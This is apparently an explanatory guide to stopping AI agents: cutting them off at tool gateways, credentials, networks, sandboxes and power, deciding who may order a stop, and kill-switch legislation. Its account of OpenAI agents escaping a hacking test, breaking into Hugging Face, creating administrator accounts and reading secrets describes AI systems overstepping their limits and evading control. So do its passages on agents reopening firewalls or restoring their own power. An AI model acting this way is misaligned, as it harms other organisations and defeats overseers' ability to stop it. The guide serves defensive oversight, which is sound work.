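- If the gateway refuses the agent by name, it can make 5 × 2 = 10.

Suppose also that one call in a hundred is a $40 refund. The first method then lets through about 60 refunds, worth $2,400. The second will most likely let through none. If the agent also had three child agents with their own tokens, working at the same pace, the first method would let through about 24,000 calls instead of 6,000.

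Shorter token lifetimes reduce the exposure. If tokens last five minutes, the agent could make at most 600 calls after the cut. Okta offers short-lived tokens, issued when the agent needs them. But agents have to keep requesting new tokens, so an outage at the identity service would halt every healthy agent within five minutes.

Revoking an agent's existing token may not cut it off at once. Many services check a token's signature and expiry date themselves, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. A gateway that checks each request against a list of blocked agents avoids this problem, provided the agent's requests go through it.

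This cut can also stop other agents. Okta's procedure includes disabling the server that issues the agent's permissions, and if other agents get their tokens from the same server, they will stop working one by one as their old tokens expire. Any key that the service never issued, such as the gift-card key the shop's agent found, will keep working. Okta reports that only 22% of organisations have identities tied to their agents. Okta sells such identities, but if the figure is roughly right, most organisations could not make this cut.

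### Outgoing network traffic

Cutting the network connection blocks even routes that nobody had listed, as long as they lead out of the machine. It also leaves the agent's process and files intact for investigators.

An agent is much easier to cut off if the network blocks everything by default. CrowdStrike keeps its hacking agents on a separate network where they can reach only the destinations they need, such as the model's address. To stop an agent there, an operator only has to remove a few allowed destinations. On an ordinary office network, which allows most outgoing traffic, the operator must either find every destination the agent uses or block the whole machine.

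NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source system for running agents in sandboxes, checks outgoing network connections, but two NVIDIA documents differ on which component does the checking. *What Is the Best Way to Prevent an AI Assistant From Making ...* (2026) claims that the sandbox's only network path is the OpenShell gateway, which evaluates each outgoing connection. *How OpenShell Works* says that the gateway stores the rules and sends them out, while a supervisor program applies them through its own proxy. The supervisor starts inside the sandbox before the agent does, and allowed traffic goes from its proxy to the outside service.

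If the supervisor can't fetch new rules, it keeps the last ones that worked. This improves reliability, because a running agent doesn't lose its access when the gateway crashes. But a stop order sent as a rule change won't reach the supervisor either, so the agent keeps whatever access it had. An owner who has lost contact with the supervisor has to stop the sandbox from outside, through the machine that runs it.

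The network rules and the sandbox seem less independent than NVIDIA says. NVIDIA describes them as two layers that would both have to fail before an unauthorised connection could succeed, but an agent that escaped from the sandbox onto the host would be outside both.

An agent with the right credential could also reopen the network. Cloud machines often have an internal address, called a metadata endpoint, where programs can collect the machine's credentials. If those credentials allow changes to the firewall, an agent that can run commands could remove the block. CrowdStrike forbids its agents to contact that address. It also keeps live keys out of the agent's process and uses a proxy to add them to outgoing requests.

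Even a secure network block leaves some work running. The agent can still delete files on its own machine. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so a transfer that has already begun may finish. If the machine sends its logs over the same network, the owner also can no longer see what the agent does next.

### The sandbox, the host and the power supply

Stopping the sandbox ends the agent's process, including anything it was doing locally. Deleting an OpenShell sandbox stops everything inside it and purges the credentials placed there, according to NVIDIA's *Create and Manage Sandboxes*. The purge removes the sandbox's copy of a key, but the payment service would still accept the key from anyone with another copy, so the owner must also revoke it.

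Deletion also destroys files that might explain what went wrong. CrowdStrike runs its agents in virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers, so staff can save a machine's current state, inspect it and restore an earlier one. The shop could do this too, because most cloud companies let customers save a machine's disk.

An owner can set a host to stop an agent without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across groups of machines, can delete an agent's sandbox after a fixed time. A sample program in Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* tests this by trying to run a command in the sandbox three seconds after the deadline and checking that it fails. CrowdStrike also sets a time limit on every run. An agent making two calls a second can still make 7,200 calls within a one-hour limit, so a timer is useful mainly for stopping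 agents that everybody has forgotten.

CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian already works on the device to find agents running inside a company and shut down those the security team hasn't approved, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). Terminating an approved agent, such as the shop's refund agent, when it starts to misbehave seems to be a different function, which was still in development two months later.

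A host often runs more than one agent, and shutting down the host stops them all. MuleSoft claims in its marketing that most platforms offer no other way to stop an agent. Owners can avoid the problem by giving each agent its own sandbox. They should also turn off any automatic restart, because hosting systems commonly treat a stopped program as a fault and start it again, even if the agent did nothing to plan for it.

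Cutting the power is the bluntest way to stop an agent, and on a personal computer the simplest. No program can undo it while the machine is off, though the agent may start again when the machine does. Anything in memory is lost, and half-written files may be damaged. In a data centre, cutting power can also affect many customers who have nothing to do with the agent. Operators there often use software to switch machines on and off remotely, so an agent with administrator access to that software could restore its own power or have a second machine take over.

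### Stopping one agent among several with the same identity

Suppose the shop grows and runs twelve refund agents, all under one account called "refunds", and one of them goes wrong. Whether the owner can stop only that agent depends on how the control point tells agents apart.

MuleSoft's block compares the name in the token, so twelve agents sharing one name would all stop together. The company asks customers to register each agent under a unique name and have their identity service put that name in the agent's tokens. The tokens also identify the person the agent is acting for, but MuleSoft uses this only for its records. With Okta's procedure, twelve agents under one record also lose access to new tokens together. With CrowdStrike's switch, whether all twelve stop together depends on whether the connected gateway identifies them as twelve callers or one.

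NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime supports running coordinated fleets of AI agents simultaneously?* (2026) describes many sandboxes under one gateway, each with its own rules. If the shop put each refund agent in its own sandbox, it could stop one of them even though all twelve used the same account. But revoking that agent's credential would affect the others too, and the payment service would record every payment under "refunds", so the shop would still have to work out which sandbox to stop.

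### Narrow cuts require better knowledge

A narrow cut does less damage to everything else, but it works only if the owner knows where the trouble is. Feldgoise and colleagues give two cases. In one, a malicious person is using a commercial AI model, and the provider could block that person's internet address or access to the model. In the other, an agent has escaped from a closed environment, and the company running it doesn't know. Nobody knows which address to block, so this case may need several broad cuts at once, which would cause more disruption and involve more organisations.

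To choose where to cut the agent off, the owner needs to know where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Feldgoise and colleagues add that the owner also needs to know how to check that the cut worked. The shop can settle some of this before an incident, for instance by writing down the payment service's emergency number, but it can't know in advance which agent will fail.

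Suppose one of the twelve refund agents is faulty and the owner needs ten minutes to identify it. Each agent makes two calls a second, and one call in a hundred is a $40 refund. If all the agents keep running, the faulty one makes 1,200 more calls, including about 12 refunds totaling $480. If the owner blocks all twelve, the shop loses ten minutes of work from the eleven healthy agents. For refunds, most owners would probably accept the delay. If the fault were only a badly worded greeting, leaving the agents running would make more sense.

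MuleSoft argues that an operator should act early on a suspicion, because a false alarm causes only a few seconds of downtime. A quickly reversible cut does make it less risky to act without full knowledge. MuleSoft also claims that a restore returns the agent to its exact earlier state "without manual data repair". That can be true only of the agent. During the stop, a customer may have cancelled an order, or the bank may have released money reserved for a half-finished payment. A restored agent working from its old notes could then make a new mistake.

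Cutting an agent off may not undo harm it has already done. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner quoted by Slashdot, calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". She thinks its usefulness depends on how soon somebody detects the problem and which systems the switch covers.

### Which cuts to combine

The best rule is to pair a narrow cut near where the agent's actions take effect with a broad cut underneath the agent, and make sure no single fault can disable both. If one administrator login controls the blocks at both the tool gateway and the model proxy, anyone who steals that login can undo both. Revoking credentials should accompany either cut, because a stolen or copied key works from any machine.

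The owner of a personal agent can make a narrow cut by removing the agent's access to a service, such as email or payments, on that service's website. The owner can do this from a phone, without touching the computer. This works only if the agent has its own revocable access. If it has the owner's password, it may be able to log in again, so the owner must change the password and end the open sessions. The broad cut is to turn off the computer or, if the agent runs on a rented machine, to shut that machine down from the cloud company's control panel. The owner needs no special product, but does need a list of the services the agent uses.

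A company with a fleet should give every agent its own identity and sandbox, because without them most of the narrow cuts above would also cut off other agents. For everyday stops, the tool gateway can then refuse calls by agent name, which works even on tokens already issued. Tokens should expire within minutes, in case an agent finds a way around the gateway. As a backup, the company needs a network block that can cut off a whole group of agents, operated through a separate login and preferably by a separate team. Blocking access to the model also helps with runaway costs and with tools that nobody knew about. It shouldn't be the only cut for agents that handle money, because the framework may still carry out requests it has already received, and those may be the expensive ones.

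An AI laboratory must assume that an agent under test can find flaws in its sandbox. Slashdot reports that the OpenAI models that broke out in July 2026 accessed Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The laboratory's broad cut should therefore run on equipment outside the machine that holds the agent, such as a separate firewall that blocks by default, with control of the chips or power as a backup. Staff should test the block before each run. EconoTimes reports that a configuration error at Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, gave models internet access during tests.

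Laboratories, unlike other owners, run their own models, so they can also stop serving a model. This halts every agent that depends on it, even if the agent's framework has moved to somebody else's machine. It would be hugely disruptive for a model with millions of users, but for an unreleased one it would mostly disrupt the laboratory's own work. The agent must have no control over the servers that would carry out the stop, which takes some care to ensure in a company whose agents help maintain its systems.

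This option fails if the agent has copied the model to outside hardware or switched to a model from another source. Then only the companies that run those machines and networks can cut it off, so the laboratory needs their emergency contacts before it starts the test.

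## Deciding who may order a stop

### The owner's own rules

The shop's owner can block the refund agent at its tools, its model or its machine, but may be on a plane when the bad refunds start. Somebody else then needs the authority to stop the agent, and the staff need to know who that is. The simplest arrangement is to name one person and a deputy in each agent's record, and to give them separate logins so that people can tell from the log which of them gave an order.

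A fatal accident that Perez recounts suggests why it helps to name someone responsible for ordering a stop. On 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two briefly pulled at him, but no rider pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may use without permission. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

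Perez uses the escalator to explain two opposite errors. People can fail to stop a dangerous machine, or they can stop a safe one, which on an escalator can throw riders off their feet. If nobody can stop a refund agent, it keeps paying bad refunds, but if anybody can, a customer angry about a refused refund could stop it. Precautions against one error tend to make the other more likely. Requiring two managers to agree on every stop would prevent a prankster from stopping the agent, but bad refunds would continue until both managers agreed.

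The owner can ease this conflict by letting more people order small stops than large ones. Any member of staff might block one agent's payments at the gateway, while only the named person or the deputy could disconnect the whole fleet. The clerk who reads customers' messages will probably notice bad refunds first. Perez separates the question of whose knowledge counts from the question of who has the power to stop. A false alarm from the clerk would delay some refunds but leave the rest of customer service running.

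The system also has to verify that the order comes from someone authorized to give it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a tester who copied the owner's display name got an agent to begin a shutdown. A stop order should therefore go to a console that checks the person's login and a second proof, such as a physical security key. A code sent by email is a poor second proof if the agent can read the owner's inbox. If the order comes by telephone, the hosting company should call back on a number already on file.

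One person should be able to stop an agent, but restarting it should take two. A mistaken restart lets the harm resume, which is usually worse than the delay caused by a mistaken stop, and the person who stopped the agent may be under pressure to get it running again. On a console like MuleSoft's, where an operator can reverse a quarantine in seconds, the owner has to add the two-person rule. One way is for each person to place a block under their own login. The first person's block stops the agent at once, the second person adds theirs when they hear of the stop, and the agent can't run until both have lifted their blocks. The second person should see evidence that somebody has found and fixed the fault. A sole trader could ask an accountant or a technician to be the second person.

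All this assumes that stopping is safe. Perez contrasts the escalator with a chemical plant, where operators must shut equipment down in sequence, and a railway, where halting one train affects others. If an agent runs a greenhouse's heating, a sudden stop on a freezing night could kill the plants, so the named person needs written shutdown steps and a way to run the heating by hand.

Clear authority would not have been enough in many past cases. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly a lack of technical means for agents. These figures are rough because they depend on which incidents people reported and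 on how the models classified what somebody could have done.

### The owner, the host, the developer and the state

Four parties may have some power to stop the shop's agent, and each has it for a different reason.

| Party | Source of its power | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Control of the agent's accounts and keys | This agent, its tools and its credentials | Jobs that other companies have accepted |
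| Hosting company | Control of the machine, and its contract with the customer | Everything the customer runs there | A copy of the agent with another host |
| Model's developer | Control of the model's servers, and its terms of use | One customer's access, or everyone's | Copies of the model on other people's machines |
| State | Whatever the law gives it | A company's service, by ordering the company to act | Anything beyond the reach of its law or of the company's controls |

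The owner should check who actually holds these powers. If a contractor opened the cloud account, the hosting company may accept orders only from the contractor. The owner should also treat each party's stop as separate. If the developer has suspended the model because of a security flaw, the owner's decision to restart doesn't override that suspension. The owner also shouldn't lift its own block just because the developer has restored the model.

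An organization targeted by an agent can defend only its own systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose agents they were, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents themselves.

The state often acts after the harm has happened, or through laws written for other purposes. A lawsuit may change how a company behaves, but it is a slow way to stop an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

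### Withdrawing an agent's authority in law

In agency law, one person, the principal, authorizes another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, the principal can usually withdraw that authority at any time, but may owe damages if doing so breaches a contract. Between the two of them, the withdrawal generally takes effect once the agent has notice of it.

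Outsiders may not know that an agent's authority has been withdrawn. If a supplier has dealt with the agent for months and nobody tells the supplier, the agent still appears to have authority. A court may then hold the principal to a deal made after the withdrawal.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so these rules don't apply to it directly, but its owner may still be liable for what it does. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. Suppose the shop's owner withdraws the courier agent's authority at three o'clock, and at four the agent accepts $25 from the courier to settle the claim for the $40 kettle. If the courier had no reason to suspect a change, the shop might have trouble getting out of the settlement. Stopping an agent should therefore include notifying the companies it deals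 with as well as disconnecting it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to join the legal and technical sides. Each agent would have a registry entry tying it to an identified legal person. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document with clauses that software can evaluate, would set out the agent's authority and be cryptographically linked to it. Software would check the clauses each time the agent acts. The paper calls revocation "the legal kill switch". In such a system, withdrawing the instrument should make the agent's next check fail, ending its permission in both law and software. If the courier's software also checked the agent's standing, it could refuse the $25 settlement.

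This again depends on complete mediation, because it would work only for acts that go through the check. It would not cover an unregistered agent or a courier outside the system. The paper lists outside participants among AULA's limits and leaves registry governance, a formal threat model and empirical validation as open questions. For now, an owner has to send the notices and revoke the credentials separately.

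The paper also makes an argument about negligence that doesn't depend on AULA. Agents have taken unauthorised and irreversible actions in published incidents, so harm of this kind is foreseeable even if nobody can predict the particular mistake. A responsible director therefore could not approve such an agent without a way to revoke its authority. If courts accept this argument, a company with no way to stop its agent would find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

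### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9917, would let the US government order AI companies to shut down their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs a covered AI system, or a product that contains one.
- It offers that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
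- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A system is covered if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices for cloud computing. The bill would not cover the shop, but it might cover the company that supplies the shop's model. It would also exclude a start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security changed the definitions in one of the yearly updates the bill requires.

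Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent services to an earlier version of it. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

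The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
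- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The second trigger requires a disaster, but the fourth sets no minimum level of harm. The shop's agent wrote itself a skill for handing out store credit, which an official could arguably call an unintended goal. The order would have to be proportionate, which might mean suspending one account, but the wording leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion.

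*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to two events of that summer, but neither clearly meets the bill's conditions for ordering a stop. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, so officials would have to argue that the exclusion for testing no longer applied once the agents had reached the open internet. In the second, the government suspended two Anthropic models in June over a known way to bypass their safeguards. A bypass that had caused no harm would probably not count as an incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter quoted in the release, describes a power to act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. In the bill, that phrase applies to the controls companies must prepare, while an order requires an incident that has already happened.

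The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but wouldn't need a judge's approval. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify this through an audit, inspection or similar check. Violating these emergency provisions could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. At the maximum rate, the penalty would reach $500 million after 25 days, which is the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

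The bill has no procedure for lifting an order once the danger has passed, which is a common gap. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

Perez wrote in early October 2026 that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI, so neither H.R. 9917 nor the Senate's bill, S. 5417, had become law by then. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

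### California and the European Union

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Under a 2025 draft of a later bill, SB 53, developers would have to disclose their ability to shut a model down but would have no duty to maintain that ability, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with executive order N-9-26, after AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a way to require a kill switch.

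The agencies' recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to develop independently verified plans for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The state's power would therefore be more of a last resort than the federal power, which doesn't depend on a refusal. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and demonstrate that they can shut down large systems.

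None of this is in force yet. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent AI audits, wants Newsom to act sooner, by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

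The European Union's AI Act is already law, and Article 14 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. Perez objects that the requirement leaves open who may stop the system, when, what a safe state is and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. A company could install the button but have nobody on duty to press it. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to 16 months, so companies need to check the date for their type of system.

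### Whether the state should have this power

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu argues that no law requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. Developers also have a reason to delay withdrawing a model, because they lose revenue when they do. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, thinks good controls would help the industry because customers would trust agents with more important work. The office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though this doesn't settle whether the government should be able to order its use.

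The events of June 2026 make a stronger case for a statute. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June and gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't identify its users' nationalities, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Officials had already found a way to force a shutdown, and a statute could at least attach conditions and a right of appeal.

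The same episode illustrates critics' fear that officials may misread a technical report, or use a stop order against a company they dislike. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under H.R. 9917, officials would have to consult two other departments and report to Congress on every order. But they wouldn't have to publish their technical evidence, and disclosure laws wouldn't apply to the non-public information that companies submit, so outsiders might be unable to tell a mistaken order from a justified one.

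Court review would come after the shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within the first 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Supporters can fairly argue that an emergency power would be useless if an appeal automatically suspended it. A sensible compromise would let the order take effect at once but expire after a week or two unless a judge extended it.

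Disruption to users is harder to avoid. The June directive applied only to foreign nationals, but everyone lost access, much as blocking one of twelve refund agents on a shared account stops them all. The bill's graduated measures would help only if companies could separate their users beforehand. The bill requires companies to notify users only "to the extent practicable" and does not guarantee advance warning. The shop could lose its agent in the middle of a Saturday, so staff need a way to issue refunds by hand.

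Anthropic restored access in stages and relaunched Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the bypass. Perez sees this as the kind of structured reopening that is almost entirely missing from current laws on stopping AI.

An order to one developer may also fail to stop the activity everywhere, for example if the agent switches to another company's model. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent at every point where somebody could halt it, with an emergency power to order interruptions at the infrastructure level. This would leave agents fewer ways to keep running, but a mistaken order to a cloud company could shut down far more than one AI system.

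## Disconnecting an agent, step by step

Once someone with the authority to stop an agent gives the order, disconnecting it takes several steps, and one person can't do them all at once. It makes sense to start with the step that is quickest to take and easiest to reverse. The slower steps can follow once the agent has lost most of its ability to do harm.

### The order, and the reasons for it

Suppose the shop's refund agent is paying people who aren't entitled to refunds. The owner first goes to the gateway and blocks every tool that can change something. This takes one action, and the owner can undo it in seconds if the alarm was false.

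Next, the owner tells the identity service to stop issuing credentials to the agent, then revokes the ones it already has. If the owner revoked them first, the agent's framework could request a new token and get it. The owner has to revoke keys from other services, such as the gift-card key, at the services that issued them. Revoking everything may require logging in to several websites, and undoing a mistake requires installing new keys, so the gateway block comes first.

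The owner then holds queues and schedules. The earlier steps have not affected the overnight queue, and a scheduled job could start the agent again at midnight. Holding the queue is better than emptying it, because it probably contains honest customers' refunds, and it records what the agent was trying to do. This step comes after blocking the agent because otherwise the agent could add more jobs after the owner had checked the queue. But if the payment service will send its batch in five minutes, the owner should call the payment service first.

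The fourth step is to isolate the host, which closes any route that bypasses the gateway. Isolation can also lock the owner out of the machine and interrupt the logs it sends elsewhere, so the owner should do it after the first three steps and keep one connection open for investigators. But if the agent is already bypassing the gateway, the owner should isolate the host at once.

The owner can now save the evidence, starting with the machine's memory, which changes constantly and is lost when the machine restarts. The disk and the logs come next. Other companies may delete their logs after a few weeks, so the owner should ask for copies early. The saved memory may contain working keys and customers' messages, so the owner should store it somewhere the agent never had access to and let few people open it.

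Last, the owner tells those affected. By then the owner should know which refunds were wrong and can avoid sending customers a second correction. But anyone who can limit the damage needs to hear much sooner. If the agent has taken another company's password, that company must change it, so a second person should call them while the first continues disconnecting the agent.

### What the owner loses by killing the process first

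Ending the process is often the most obvious step, and it stops whatever the agent is doing on that machine. But it also erases everything the framework kept only in memory, which might include the latest part of the conversation, temporary keys, the names of child agents and a list of refunds in progress. The owner then can't tell from the agent's records whether a particular refund went out, and may not know which child agents to look for. Meanwhile, the child agents and the overnight queue keep running, and the hosting system may restart the agent with credentials that still work.

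Saved files can matter for reasons nobody expected. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI was investigating agents that had broken into its research systems. Its responders had copied the files in an outside storage account before removing them, and they found credentials for Hugging Face among the files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in by an unknown attacker. From this, the two companies began to realise that they were investigating the same incident.

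Killing the process first is still right when the agent is destroying files on its own machine, because losing files is worse than losing evidence. It is also right when the owner has no other working control.

### A personal agent on a home computer

The owner of an AI agent is at work when a friend calls about strange emails. The agent, which runs on the owner's home computer, is sending them, and it can also use a calendar and a shopping account. The owner should use a phone to disconnect it, because an agent that can run commands on the computer may be able to read a new password typed there.

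1. Model key. On the model provider's website, delete the key that the agent uses. A home computer rarely has a gateway, and this is the closest thing to one, since it affects every tool at once. The agent may still carry out the last requests the model made. If the model runs on the computer itself, start with the network.
2. Account permissions. On each service's security page, remove the agent's access, beginning with anything that can spend money and then email. If the agent had the owner's own password, change it and sign out of all sessions. Check for emails scheduled to go out later, because the email service will send those without the agent.
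3. Network. Block the computer in the router's app, or ask someone at home to unplug the router. The phone will need mobile data after that.
4. Power. Turn the computer off, unless an expert is going to examine it. Before reconnecting it to the network, turn off the setting that starts the agent automatically.

Revoking the agent's permissions comes before cutting its network connection because the permissions are stored with the services, and anyone with a copied key could use them from another machine. Someone sitting next to the computer while the agent deletes family photos should ignore this sequence and hold down the power button.

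If OpenClaw had its own access to Summer Yue's mailbox, she might have been able to stop the deletions by using her phone to remove that access at the email provider. That requires the list of services on the phone and a way to get login codes outside the inbox that the agent can read.

### One company agent among hundreds

A company follows the general order, but at each step it also has to avoid stopping the wrong agent.

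| Step | What the responder does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Blocks the agent's unique identifier at every gateway | One gateway doesn't have the block |
| Credentials | Disables the agent's record, then revokes its tokens and its child agents' tokens | Several agents share a key |
| Queues and schedules | Holds jobs that carry the agent's identifier and turns off automatic restarts | Jobs show only a shared account name |
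| Host | Isolates the agent's sandbox | Healthy agents run in the same sandbox |
| Evidence | Saves the sandbox's memory and disk, then collects logs from the gateway, identity service and model provider | The agent could edit some of the logs |
| Notices | Calls partners who need to act, then informs customers and staff | Two people give different accounts |

The choice is hardest when the faulty agent shares a key with healthy ones. If the gateway block is holding, staff can give the healthy agents new keys before revoking the old one, so nobody else loses service. If the faulty agent can get around the gateway, staff have to revoke the shared key immediately, even though the other agents will stop too. Each time staff cut off access, somebody should check that a few neighbouring agents are still working.

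### Asking first or holding first

With a manual trigger, an alarm goes to a person, and the agent keeps working until that person stops it. With an automatic trigger, the alarm puts the agent's actions on hold, and the person decides whether to release them.

Suppose the refund agent issues 20 refunds a minute, each for $40, and the person takes 12 minutes to decide. If the alarm is real and every refund is bad, asking first lets through 20 × 12 = 240 refunds, worth $9,600, while holding first lets through none. But if the alarm is false, holding first delays 240 honest customers. The first waits 12 minutes and the last hardly at all, so the average wait is about six minutes.

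The better choice depends on how many alarms are false and how much a delay costs. If half the alarms are false, asking first loses an average of $4,800 per alarm. Holding first delays an average of 120 honest customers per alarm, so it is cheaper unless each delay costs the shop more than $40 ($4,800 ÷ 120). The table shows the same calculation for less reliable alarms.

| False alarms in every 100 | Average loss per alarm from asking first | Holding first is cheaper if each delayed customer costs less than |
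|---|---|---|
| 50 | $4,800 | $40.00 |
| 90 | $960 | $4.44 |
| 99 | $96 | $0.40 |

Delaying a refund by six minutes probably does the shop very little harm, because the customer's bank may take days to show the money anyway. Holding refunds first therefore looks sensible even when nine in ten alarms are false. The case for holding is weaker if the shop can recover some of the money, or if a real fault affects only some of the refunds.

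Frequent false alarms also cause a problem that the table leaves out. Ten a day would hold up refunds for two hours in total, and staff would soon start releasing them without checking them. At that point the owner needs a better alarm. At night, the comparison shifts toward holding first. If nobody sees the alarm for eight hours, asking first could let through 9,600 refunds, worth $384,000, while holding first could leave the same number of customers waiting until morning.

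An automatic trigger can carry out part of the procedure, such as holding refunds, and leave a person to decide whether to revoke credentials and isolate the host. OpenAI gives developers a monitor that can stop an agent's conversation automatically, but tells them that a flag is a reason to review the agent's actions, not proof that the agent disobeyed instructions. Automated monitors also miss some harmful behaviour, so staff need a manual trigger that works when no alarm has sounded.

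### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents escaped their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and limited private data. They also downloaded four private code repositories, but OpenAI's customers lost no data.

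OpenAI had already missed chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. But according to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal service by using it heavily. The next day responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 8 July.

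Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

OpenAI's response on 19 July shows the damage agents can do when the decision to stop them is slow. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and OpenAI cut the research environment's outgoing network access.

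Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the main model's family and had locked away the models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic. A company with hundreds of agents could easily overlook one in the same way.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

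*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out OpenAI's new rule for likely violations of a critical security boundary. When the monitoring system detects one, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under the new rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. On 27 June, by contrast, responders investigated and let the test continue. A 30-minute limit on the 19 July alert would have expired at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But that alert came from a different security tool, and OpenAI's account doesn't establish that it would have received the highest priority.

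The rule is a compromise between asking first and holding first, but it would be too slow for the refund agent. At $800 a minute, 30 minutes of bad refunds would cost $24,000. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to send the alert after its monitors detect a problem, which could bring the total to $48,000. A research team may reasonably want that time because a needless pause can interrupt an expensive experiment, but a shop that can hold refunds with little disruption shouldn't adopt the same time limits.

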